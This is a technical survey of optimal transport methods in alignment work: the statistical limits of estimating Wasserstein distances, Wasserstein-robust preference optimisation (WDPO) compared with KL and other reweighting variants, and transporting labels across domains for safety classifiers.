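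The distance between two distributions is somewhat easier to estimate when they are clearly different. For $W_2$ in more than four dimensions, Chewi and colleagues report an error of order $n^{-2/d}$ when the true distance is well above zero. At $d = 20$, halving the error then takes 1,024 times as much data, instead of about a million times as much. That is still impractical, and the improvement disappears when the two distributions are close, as they usually are when a developer checks whether a small update changed a model.

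### Why identical distributions look different

Suppose we draw two samples of 500 points each from a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions whose coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true $W_1$ distance is zero because both samples come from the same distribution. But two random points from this Gaussian lie about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 44.7$ apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. Even the closest of the 250,000 pairs between the samples is about 40 apart, so the estimated $W_1$ is at least about 40.

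Shifting the second distribution by 5 along one coordinate, or five standard deviations, raises the true $W_1$ from 0 to 5, but it raises the distance between a typical pair only from 44.7 to 45.0. The raw estimate is almost the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of the change.

Estimates of $W_1$ from samples are noisy and also biased upward. In the dual form, the solver in effect picks the function whose averages differ most between the two samples, so the function fits chance differences as well as real ones.

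The bias is fairly stable. Weed and Bach prove that the distance between a sample and its distribution stays close to its expected value. In the Gaussian example, the shift adds about 25 to the squared $W_2$ estimate, while the estimate varies by only about 3 from one pair of samples to the next. So we can detect the shift, but only if we know what value to expect without one.

Splitting a dataset gives a rough baseline. Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers from each of two models. They can randomly split the old model's answers into halves, compute the distance between the halves, and repeat this many times. They can then compare these distances with the distance between 500 old answers and 500 new ones. Using all 1,000 answers from each model would make the comparison unfair, because the bias is smaller for larger samples.

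A permutation test uses all the data:

1. Compute the distance between the two datasets.
2. Pool the datasets and randomly divide the pool into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between the groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 999 times.
5. Count how many of the 999 distances are at least as large as the original, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

If both datasets come from the same distribution, the original split is one more random split, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. This requires independent examples. Ten answers to the same prompt, or a hundred activations from the same text, are not independent, so the user should shuffle whole prompts or texts. The test doesn't measure how large a difference is.

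A valid test can still have little power. Chewi and colleagues consider the Wasserstein distance a poor basis for tests even in moderate dimensions. $W_1$ is sensitive to every difference between distributions, which leaves it weak at detecting any particular one. A test that compares means can't distinguish a standard Gaussian from a fair coin that gives $+1$ or $-1$, but it detects shifts in the mean very well. In the Gaussian example, the length of the difference of means rises from about 2.0 to 5.4, while chance changes it by only about 0.05. For a developer worried about a shift in the mean, comparing means is much better than using $W_1$.

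### When the data are simpler than their space

Real data rarely fill their space. A curve in a thousand dimensions is still a curve, and a moderate number of small balls can cover it. Weed and Bach base their results on this kind of counting. If covering the data takes $N_\varepsilon$ balls of diameter $\varepsilon$, the dimension at that scale is

$$d_\varepsilon = \frac{\log N_\varepsilon}{\log (1/\varepsilon)}.$$

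For well-behaved data on a smooth five-dimensional surface, $d_\varepsilon$ approaches 5 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The $W_1$ error then falls like $n^{-1/5}$, however many coordinates the vectors have.

The data only need to lie near such a surface, provided the sample is not too large. Weed and Bach scale the space so that no two points are more than 1 apart. If the data stay within 0.01 of a suitable five-dimensional set, their theorem gives the $n^{-1/5}$ rate up to about 41 million samples. Beyond that, the slower rate of the full space can take over.

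Clusters help even more. For ten clusters of radius 0.01, Weed and Bach prove that the expected $W_1$ error is at most $12\sqrt{10/n}$ for up to 25,000 samples. The $n^{-1/2}$ rate is excellent, but the constant is large. Since the error can't exceed 1 in this space, the bound is uninformative until $n$ passes 1,440. Many labelled alignment datasets are smaller than that.

A user who relies on low dimension has to check for it and can't create it. A simple check is to measure the distance between random halves of the data at several sample sizes. If doubling the sample cuts that distance by 13%, the data behave as if they had five dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, the cut would be 0.07%. The fast rate also describes only coarse structure. If "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" fall in the same tiny cluster, an accurate estimate of the distance between clusters doesn't capture the difference in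 dose.

Hundrieser, Staudt and Munk (2022) prove in *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* that the simpler of the two distributions determines how fast the error in the transport cost shrinks. If one distribution lies on a $d$-dimensional surface, the error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/d}$ for costs of limited steepness, even if the other distribution fills a space of much higher dimension. For smoother costs such as squared distance, the rate improves to $n^{-2/d}$ when $d$ is above 4. If one distribution has only finitely many points, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$.

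The proof uses duality. For a general cost, the dual problem involves one function on each distribution, and the best choice of one function determines the other. The complexity of the simpler distribution therefore limits the error from sampling.

A developer could use this result by comparing a model's answers with a fixed list of 50 approved answers, but the guarantee would then cover only the distance to that list. If the list is a small sample of everything the developer would approve, the distance to that larger set remains hard to estimate. When a developer compares two versions of a language model, neither version's distribution of answers is likely to be simple.

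### Changing the distance

If the data are not simple, the user can replace the Wasserstein distance with something easier to estimate. Under suitable conditions, the replacements in this section all have an $n^{-1/2}$ rate, but each lacks some advantage of the Wasserstein distance.

**Smoothing.** The smoothed distance adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both distributions. Nietert, Goldfeld and Kato (2021), in *Smooth p-Wasserstein Distance*, prove the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for distributions with light enough tails. They also show that smoothing changes $W_1$ by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{d+4}$. In 1,000 dimensions with $\sigma = 0.1$, this allows a change of 6.3, which is more than the whole shift in the Gaussian example. Chewi and colleagues point out that when $\sigma$ is small, the constant in front of $n^{-1/2}$ unavoidably grows exponentially with the dimension. As $\sigma$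 grows without limit, the smoothed distance becomes the length of the difference of means, which a user could compute directly from the two averages.

**Entropic regularisation.** Nietert and colleagues cite the same rate for the entropic cost when the cost function is smooth and the data are bounded. The constant again has to grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because the entropic cost then approaches the ordinary cost, which has no such rate. A large $\varepsilon$ makes the estimate stable, but the cost being estimated blurs detail that switching to the Sinkhorn divergence doesn't restore.

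**Slicing.** The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the points onto random lines, computes the one-dimensional distance on each line by sorting, and averages the results. For bounded data, the exponent in its convergence rate doesn't depend on dimension, and sorting is fast. But a difference along one direction nearly vanishes on most lines. In the Gaussian example, projection reduces the shift of 5 to an average length of 0.13. The max-sliced distance keeps the full shift because it uses the line with the largest gap. Chewi and colleagues show that it also has an $n^{-1/2}$ rate for bounded data, although finding that line is computationally harder. Smoothing recovers the ordinary distance as $\sigma$ goes to zero, but neither sliced version has a setting that does so.

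An alternative to transport is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between two samples, using a similarity function called a kernel. If no point's similarity to itself exceeds 1, the expected MMD between a sample of $n$ points and the distribution it came from is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions. Chewi and colleagues caution that MMD achieves this rate partly by being less sensitive to differences between distributions. It is still a sensible alternative. A paper that reports success with a Wasserstein distance in high dimensions should show that MMD or a difference of means did worse.

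### Mini-batches add their own bias

Transport is also hard to compute on large datasets. A common shortcut is to divide both datasets into small batches, solve one transport problem for each pair of batches, and average the costs. Alvarez-Melis, Mackey and colleagues (2022), in *Budget-Constrained Bounds for Mini-Batch Estimation of Optimal Transport*, explain that this average is never below the cost for the full samples and is often well above it. Joining the batch plans gives a valid plan for the full problem, but rarely an optimal one.

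Suppose both datasets contain the scores 0 and 10, so the full transport cost is zero. With batches of one score, the shortcut may pair 0 with 10 and 10 with 0, for an average cost of 10. Averaging over many random batches gives about 5. Using more batches makes the estimate more stable but doesn't reduce its bias, which depends on the batch size, so a million examples split into batches of 64 still have the bias of samples of 64.

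Alvarez-Melis and colleagues reduce the bias by treating each batch as a point. They solve the transport problem between every pair of batches, then use the resulting costs to find the best matching of batches. In the example, this recovers the correct cost of zero. Without parallel computing, solving every pair can take as long as solving the full problem, so they also propose methods that solve only a chosen number of pairs. In their tests on image data, these methods detected differences between samples almost as well as methods that need much more computation. That helps with a permutation test, where the same bias affects every split, but is less useful to someone who needs the distance itself.

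### A distance is easier to estimate than a map

A distance is one number, while a map has to give a destination for every point, including points outside the sample. An optimal plan between samples covers only the sampled points, so the user needs another rule to decide where a new point goes, such as copying the move of the nearest sampled point.

In the Gaussian example, the true optimal transport map moves every point by 5. With 500 examples, an exact solver returns a plan between the samples that moves each point by more than 40, almost entirely in irrelevant directions. The difference of means is off by about 2, so the crude edit of shifting every point by that difference is far closer to the true map.

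Matching the target distribution does not guarantee a correct map either. Sending every $x$ to $-x$ maps a standard Gaussian exactly onto itself, but the optimal map leaves every point where it is. Chewi and colleagues show that if the estimated map is close to the true one, the moved points will have nearly the right distribution, but that the converse does not hold. A user who wants to move individual labels or activations should therefore compare where individual points land with their true destinations whenever some true pairs are available.

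Restricting the map makes it easier to learn. If the user assumes an affine map, as between Gaussians, they only need to estimate the means and covariances, and the squared error of the map shrinks roughly like $1/n$. But a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 500 examples, the estimated covariance has zero variance in at least 3,597 directions, so the user can't invert it, as the Gaussian map from the first section requires. Panaretos and Zemel (2018) note in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* that the formula can still work if the target also has zero variance in every direction where the source does. Two separate samples will almost never satisfy that condition, so the user has to simplify the covariance estimates first.

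A stricter option is to sort each coordinate separately, as some methods for editing activations do. Each coordinate is then a one-dimensional problem with a fast rate, but the map ignores how coordinates vary together. Reward scores are already one-dimensional, so methods that transport only those scores get the fast rate without this limitation.

### Failures that never enter the sample

Suppose a new model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000, and the old model never does. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous answer. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs about 30,000 answers. If the model gives a million answers a day, about 100 of them will be dangerous.

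The convergence theorems still hold here because such a failure hardly affects the distance. If a dangerous answer lies one unit from the nearest ordinary answer, the failures add about 0.0001 to $W_1$. A sample can miss all of them and still approximate the distribution very well in $W_1$. Weed and Bach's definitions of dimension also leave out a small fraction of the mass, which is reasonable for estimating an average distance, but that fraction could contain the rare harms an evaluator is looking for.

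Raising the cost of dangerous answers gives them more weight in the objective, but a sample may still contain none. Suppose moving mass between safe and dangerous answers costs 10,000 per unit and all other moves are free. The true transport cost is now 1. With 1,000 answers from the new model, the estimate is 0 about 90% of the time and 10 about 9% of the time. The estimate is correct on average, but no sample of this size can produce one near 1.

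Smoothing doesn't help, because it only spreads mass around answers the developer has already seen. A permutation test can't detect a missing failure either. The developer needs different data, for example from testers who deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. The frequencies of those answers in the test data won't match their frequencies in ordinary use, so the default equal weights would be wrong. Correcting the weights requires an estimate of how often users will provoke these failures, which transport can't provide.

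## Can transport measure or guard against distribution shift?

A Wasserstein distance between test data and deployment data measures how far the data has shifted. Developers usually care more about how much worse the model performs after the shift. Duality turns a bound on the distance into a bound on the drop in performance, and some training methods use the same idea to prepare a model for shifts.

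### From distance to performance

Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on request $x$. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $\ell/L$ is one of the functions $f$ in the dual definition of $W_1$. For test requests $P$ and deployment requests $Q$, this gives the bound from the first section:

$$\big|\text{average of } \ell \text{ over } Q - \text{average of } \ell \text{ over } P\big| \le L \cdot W_1(P, Q).$$

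Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the average loss in testing was 0.05, and $W_1 = 0.1$. If $L = 2$, the average can change by at most 0.2, so the average loss in deployment is at most 0.25. If $L = 20$, the bound on the change is 2, which gives no information because an average between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1. The same is true for any $L$ of 10 or more.

Nobody knows $L$ for a language model, and testing can only establish a minimum value. The reversed study-drug instruction in Frias's audit had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, or a distance of about 0.28 between embeddings of length 1. If a model handles one instruction perfectly and fails completely on the other, $L$ is at least 3.5. If another one-word change moves the embedding by only 0.01 and also turns perfect performance into complete failure, $L$ is at least 100, and the bound is useless for any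 $W_1$ above 0.01.

The upward bias in estimates of $W_1$ loosens the bound further. In the earlier Gaussian example, the estimate was about 40 when the true distance was zero, so even $L = 0.1$ would give a bound of 4.

The bound also assumes that the correct answers stay the same. If users keep asking who the prime minister is and an election changes the answer, a model that gives the old name becomes wrong, but $W_1$ is still zero because the distribution of requests hasn't changed. We can fix this by including the correct answer in each point, so that a changed answer adds to the distance. But then the developer needs correct answers for the deployment data, and could use them to compute the average loss directly. So the bound is mainly useful when the deployment data have no labels and the developer has good reason to think that the correct answers haven't changed.

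### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses distance before deployment. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training data $\hat P$, it minimises the worst average loss over a set of distributions. In Wasserstein DRO, this set is a ball, which contains every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of the training data:

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{Q:\, W(Q, \hat P) \le \rho} \ \text{average of } \ell(z; \theta) \text{ over } z \text{ drawn from } Q.$$

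Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $z$ for one example. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) describes the radius $\rho$ as a transport budget. Every distribution in the ball results from moving the training data at a total transport cost of at most $\rho$.

In the worst distribution, this budget goes where the loss rises fastest. Suppose two training examples each have half the mass. The loss rises by up to 3 per unit of distance near the first and by up to 4 near the second. With $W_1$ and a radius of 0.1, the worst choice uses the whole budget to move the second example by 0.2. Its loss rises by 0.8, so the average loss rises by 0.4. $W_2$ penalizes long moves more heavily, so the worst choice moves both examples, by about 0.085 and 0.113. The average loss then rises by about 0.35, which is the radius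 times the root mean square of the two slopes.

For small radii, the same calculation works for any number of examples. Wasserstein DRO with $W_2$ is then close to ordinary training with a penalty:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i; \theta) + \rho \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\nabla_z \ell(z_i; \theta)\|^2}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_z \ell$ measures how steeply the loss changes as the example $z$ changes. The penalty therefore favours models whose loss changes little when the training examples change slightly.

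Sometimes a model needs to be sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose a safety classifier trains on "Take 5 mg" with the label "safe". If the cost function assigns a low cost to changing the text and a high cost to changing the label, the Wasserstein ball can include distributions in which "Take 50 mg" is also labeled "safe". Robust training then pushes the classifier to treat a tenfold overdose like the correct dose. Embeddings often place such texts close together, so a poor cost function can make robust training worse than ordinary training.

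*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a KL ball reweights examples, while a Wasserstein ball can also move them to new places. If the training data contain no prompts in Swahili, reweighting can't create any. A Wasserstein ball can include them, but it offers no evidence about which answers Swahili speakers prefer.

### Wasserstein direct preference optimisation

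The most direct use of Wasserstein DRO in alignment is a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO computes a margin

$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+ | x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ | x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- | x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- | x)}\right)$$

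and minimises the loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) addresses the concern that users in other regions or demographic groups may prefer different answers from the people who supplied the training data. Its Wasserstein version, WDPO, minimises the worst DPO loss over all distributions in a Wasserstein ball around the training distribution. Each data point consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one, so in theory all of these can shift. The theory doesn't specify the distance between data points, which leaves open whether a reworded prompt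 is a smaller change than a reversed preference.

The practical algorithm uses the gradient penalty above, which settles this question as a side effect. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), so the loss has no gradient with respect to the text itself. Xu and colleagues instead take the gradient with respect to the vectors that the model's embedding layer assigns to the tokens, so the cost in practice is distance between token vectors. The label has no such gradient, so the penalty doesn't represent the shift that motivated the method, in which a group reads the same two answers and prefers the other one.

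The algorithm departs from the theory in other ways too. The theorem behind the penalty assumes that the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it doesn't cover a shift that stays the same size as the dataset grows. Small batches made the square root noisy, so Xu and colleagues dropped it and used the squared gradient. They justify this as an upper bound because $\sqrt{x} < x$, but that is only true when $x$ is above 1. If the mean squared gradient is 0.01, the new penalty is a tenth of the original. The squared penalty can also be justified as an approximation to a version of DRO that penalizes squared distance instead of limiting it, but in that version $\rho_0$ is no longer a radius.

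#### The sample-complexity theorem

Xu and colleagues prove a theorem for log-linear models, whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, up to a normalising term. Let $\theta_n$ be the WDPO parameters from $n$ comparisons and $\theta^*$ the parameters that unlimited data would give at the same radius. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\|\theta_n - \theta^*\|^2 \le \sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{\gamma^2\lambda^2 n}}.$$

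The constants $K$ and $\gamma$ depend on $\beta$ and on the largest allowed parameters, while $\lambda$ measures how well the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space. The error bound for WDPO shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, against $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for WDPO and four times as much for DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close this gap.

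The theorem's bound still depends on the number of features $d$ through $\lambda$, although it seems to avoid the slow $n^{-1/d}$ rate of Wasserstein distances by using only averages of a bounded loss instead of estimating a distance. Feature vectors in the theorem have length at most 1, so $\lambda$ is at most $4/d$. If parameter vectors also have length at most 1, no two are more than 2 apart, so the squared error can't exceed 4. With ten features and $\beta = 0.1$, even the best possible $\lambda$ gives a 95% confidence bound that falls below 4 only after about 1.7 million comparisons.

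The proof also has a gap. It establishes convergence for parameters fixed in advance, then applies the result to parameters chosen from the data, as Sahu and Wells (2026) point out in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*. They supply the missing step for their own method, a robust version of REBEL, an algorithm that trains a model to match differences in reward between answers. They also prove an $n^{-1/2}$ rate for this method under extra conditions. In their conclusion, they treat the same rate for DPO as a conjecture.

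Even a flawless theorem of this kind would only describe how quickly training approaches the best parameters for the chosen ball. How well those parameters work in deployment depends on whether the ball contains the deployment distribution.

#### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues compared WDPO with DPO and with KLDPO, which uses a KL ball. KLDPO gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss. An example whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight at $\tau = 0.05$ and about 22,000 times the weight at $\tau = 0.005$.

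In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear. They then scored its output with increasing weight on anger. As that weight increased, DPO's performance fell, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly stable. In another experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures of two scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five test scores, including three that were not used in training.

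They also tested larger models on six public benchmarks, including IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and MATH. The table gives percentages, and where they tried two settings, it shows the better result.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MATH | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | DPO | 48 | 8 | 28 |
| Llama 1B | WDPO | 52 | 9 | 29 |
| Llama 1B | KLDPO | 56 | 8 | 29 |
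| Llama 3B | DPO | 55 | 8 | 33 |
| Llama 3B | WDPO | 62 | 6 | 34 |
| Llama 3B | KLDPO | 74 | 19 | 39 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | 62 | 3 | 37 |
| Llama 8B | KLDPO | 75 | 22 | 42 |

WDPO improved the average by only about one point. KLDPO, which uses no transport, did as well on the smallest model and much better on the 3B model. WDPO has no result at 8B because it needs two gradient computations per step, which required more compute than was available.

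These benchmarks mostly test skills, not changed preferences. Xu and colleagues also don't report the models' scores before preference training. An 8B model that scores 3% on MATH after DPO may have lost ability during training, so KLDPO may have scored higher only because it did less damage.

In a more relevant test, Sahu and Wells trained models on ArmoRM's preferences and tested them on HH-RLHF, a separate dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted how often training had made the human-preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

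| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| WDPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL, not robust | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| REBEL with Wasserstein | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| REBEL with KL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| REBEL with chi-squared | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The reported uncertainty for DPO and WDPO is about 1.5 points, so WDPO's advantage of 1.3 to 1.4 points could be noise. Ordinary REBEL, which has no robust training, did slightly better than WDPO. KL beat Wasserstein in all four comparisons, though never by more than 1.2 points. Chi-squared, which also reweights examples, did best. Robust training may well help here, but these results don't favour transport over reweighting.

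### Other ways to define a nearby distribution

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies DRO to reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO. It uses total variation, which is the share of probability that has to change for one distribution to become another, and chi-squared in some extra experiments. Sahu and Wells mistakenly describe it as also using Wasserstein distances.

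Their algorithm reweights the examples in each training batch. With ten examples and a radius of 0.2, it removes the two with the lowest loss and gives their weight to the one with the highest, which then counts three times as much as before. At a radius of 1, the highest-loss example gets all the weight.

Total variation is formally a transport distance, with a cost of 1 for moving mass between any two different points. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses this cost for groups of users because groups have no natural distances between them. For text, however, this cost treats a corrected typo and a reversed instruction as equally large changes, so it loses the main advantage of transport, which is that it accounts for how far apart points are.

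Jian and Yang also offer the most promising fix for WDPO's problem with labels. They use separate balls, each with its own radius, for the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferences. For preferences, the transport cost is that of flipping a label. Reversing a comparison with margin $m$ raises its DPO loss by exactly $m$. If up to 10% of the labels can be flipped in the worst case, a comparison with a positive margin gets an extra penalty of $0.1m$. At $m = 2$, this raises the loss from about 0.13 to 0.33. The penalty discourages the model from becoming very confident about preferences that other people may not share.

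### Choosing the radius

The radius may have to cover error from a finite sample, a real shift between training and deployment, or both. Most rules for choosing it address only sampling error.

One approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the true training distribution with, say, 95% confidence. In high dimensions, the Wasserstein distance converges slowly, which can make this ball very large. For an electricity-grid problem, *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric* (2017) found a standard radius of this kind too conservative to improve much on an older robust method. Smaller radii are possible for specific tasks. For logistic regression, *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) gives a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples. The ball also doesn't have to be centred on the training data. *Learning the Center and Radius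 of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) learns the centre and the radius, and the guarantee still holds if the ball contains the true distribution with the stated confidence.

Another way to choose the radius is by trial and error. In a study of where to send mobile facilities, *Distributionally Robust Optimization Approaches* (2020) tries several radii, finds the best one in each of 30 trials, and averages the results. Smaller samples need larger radii.

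Neither approach measures a future shift. More training data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the difference between last year's users and next year's. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes a known limit on the size of the shift in its guarantees. A developer could estimate this limit from past changes, for example by comparing requests from successive quarters, but the next change may be larger.

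If the radius is zero, DRO is ordinary training. If it is too small, the deployment distribution lies outside the ball and the guarantee doesn't apply. If it is too large, the model trains for extreme cases and can fail at ordinary ones. Mandal and colleagues' results with total variation show how unpredictable the effect of the radius can be. The table gives accuracy at choosing the better of two answers.

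| Radius | Reward model on RewardBench | DPO on the training source | DPO on HHH Alignment | DPO on MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3% | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 0.8 | 54.1% | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

The reward model gained 0.6 points at a radius of 0.2, then lost 12 points when the radius doubled to 0.4. At a radius of 1, it did no better than guessing. DPO tolerated much larger radii, and the best one differed between the two outside test sets, HHH Alignment and MT Bench. Choosing the best radius from these results requires data from the new distribution, which a developer won't have before a real shift.

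Robust DPO also improved most steadily on data from its own training source. So some of the benefit probably comes from giving hard examples more weight, which can help even without distribution shift.

### Do the tests resemble deployment?

Most of the shifts that Xu and colleagues test are changes in the weights on a reward model's scores. This makes the size of the shift easy to control, but real users may care about something that none of the scores measure. The HH-RLHF test is more realistic because both the prompts and the source of the judgements change, but it is also the test where WDPO's advantage over DPO could be noise.

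Deployment brings changes that none of these experiments cover, such as new languages, new tools and users who search for failures. A Wasserstein ball limits only the average distance that requests move. A $W_1$ ball of radius 0.1 can include a distribution in which 1% of requests move a distance of 10. Those requests may be jailbreaks that always succeed, but if the loss lies between 0 and 1, they raise the average loss by at most 0.01. Training on the worst average loss in the ball therefore gives little protection against rare attacks.

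Robust training also can't correct a reward that is wrong from the start. When only the proportions of known request types change, adjusting their weights is a more direct solution than robust training.

A better experiment would use real changes over time. Researchers could train on one year's comparisons, choose the radius using the next year's, and test on the year after that. They should compare WDPO with KLDPO, early stopping, and ordinary DPO with a few hundred labelled comparisons from the new users. The last option may be hard to beat, because new comparisons are direct evidence of how preferences changed, whereas a Wasserstein ball only assumes a limit on the size of the change.

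## Can transport carry labels to a new domain?

Robust training prepares a model for shifts the developer hasn't seen yet, but often the developer already has data from the new setting and lacks only the labels. For example, a company might have 10,000 English prompts labelled "harmful" or "benign" and a large set of unlabelled Korean prompts. Domain adaptation is the problem of using labelled data from one setting (the source) to classify unlabelled data from another (the target). A transport plan between the two sets links every Korean prompt to labelled English prompts. This helps only if the plan links harmful prompts to harmful ones, and even a perfect embedding doesn't guarantee that.

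### Moving the labelled examples

Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, move the source examples onto the target and keep their labels:

1. Give every example equal weight, and use squared Euclidean distance as the cost.
2. Solve for a transport plan, usually with an entropic term.
3. Move each source example to the weighted average of its destinations, which is the barycentric projection from the first section.
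4. Train a classifier on the moved examples and apply it to the target.

The plan in step 2 doesn't use the labels, so a target example can receive mass from both classes. Courty and colleagues discourage this with a penalty. For each target example and each class, they take the vector of masses arriving from the source examples in that class, and the penalty is the sum of these vectors' lengths. A target example that receives one unit from each of two harmful examples adds $\sqrt{2}$ to the penalty, while one that receives one unit from a harmful example and one from a benign example adds 2.

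The method assumes that some transformation of the inputs turns the source into the target without changing any labels, and that optimal transport can find it. Courty and colleagues prove that exact transport finds it when every target example is $Ax + b$ for a distinct source example $x$, all weights are equal, and $A$ only stretches or squeezes the data along perpendicular axes. The proof doesn't cover rotations. When they rotated two interlocking crescents by 20 degrees, transport cut the classification error from 10% to 3%, but at 90 degrees the error with transport was 51%, no better than guessing between the two classes. Nobody knows in advance whether the change from English to Korean acts like a stretch or a rotation in a given embedding.

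### Transporting inputs and labels together

Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, put the labels into the cost function. The target labels are unknown, so they use the predictions of the classifier $f$ that they are training:

$$c = \alpha\, d(x_s, x_t) + \ell(y_s, f(x_t)).$$

The first term is the distance between a source input and a target input. The second is the loss from predicting $f(x_t)$ when the source label is $y_s$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The algorithm alternates between solving for the best plan with $f$ fixed and retraining $f$ with the plan fixed so that each prediction agrees with the labels of the source examples linked to it. Because no example has to move, the method avoids averages that land where the target has no data. But if the classifier mislabels a piece of harmful Korean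 slang as benign, the label term favors matching it to benign English prompts, and retraining can reinforce the error.

Courty and colleagues bound the target error by the sum of the transport cost, a sampling term, the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains, and a term that is small only if inputs that the plan links usually have similar labels. The developer can compute the transport cost but needs target labels to check the last two terms.

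### What happens when the proportions differ

Both methods give every example equal weight. Suppose 10% of the source prompts and 50% of the target prompts are harmful. The harmful source prompts hold only 10% of the mass, so a balanced plan must match at least 40% of the target mass, all of it harmful, to benign source prompts. This is true however good the embedding is, as with the refusals in the first section.

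The resulting labels can be even worse. If an entropic plan spreads mass evenly within each cluster, every harmful target prompt gets 20% of its mass from harmful source prompts and 80% from benign ones. If we then give each target prompt the label that most of its incoming mass carries, we label them all benign. Training on moved examples has the same problem, because 80% of the mass in the harmful cluster has a benign label. The joint method can lower its transport cost by predicting that only 10% of the target is harmful.

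The reverse case is probably more common in safety work, since developers collect many harmful examples for training but few real requests are harmful. If 50% of the source prompts and 0.1% of the target prompts are harmful, a balanced plan matches harmful source prompts to benign target prompts that make up at least 49.9% of the target mass.

*On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, for any map that carries the target distribution onto the source, the average label mismatch is at least the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions. In the first example this sum is $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$. Each match between a harmful and a benign prompt counts as 2 in the paper's measure, so at least 40% of the mass is matched this way.

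### Why matching distributions can raise the error

Label shift means the class proportions change while the examples within each class keep the same distribution. Real shifts are rarely that simple. Korean insults, for example, don't look like English ones. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) assume only that some representation, such as an embedding, gives each class the same distribution in both domains.

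Many neural methods instead train the embedding until the source and target have the same overall distribution. If they succeed, any classifier on that embedding flags the same share $q$ of prompts in both domains. With 10% harmful prompts in the source and 50% in the target, the source error is at least $|q - 0.1|$ and the target error is at least $|q - 0.5|$. The two errors add up to at least 40%, so a classifier that is perfect on the source gets at least 40% of the target wrong. The original embedding might have supported a perfect classifier for both domains, in which case matching the distributions caused all of this error.

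Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect matching:

$$\text{source error} + \text{target error} \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{D_Y} - \sqrt{D_Z}\Big)^2.$$

Here $D_Y$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, between the two domains' labels, and $D_Z$ is the same divergence between their embeddings. The bound holds when $D_Y$ is at least as large as $D_Z$. Matching the embeddings more closely reduces $D_Z$, which raises the minimum error. Other adaptation methods have this problem too. *RLSbench* (2023) finds it in all the popular methods it tests, and resampling the data to correct the class balance helps all of them.

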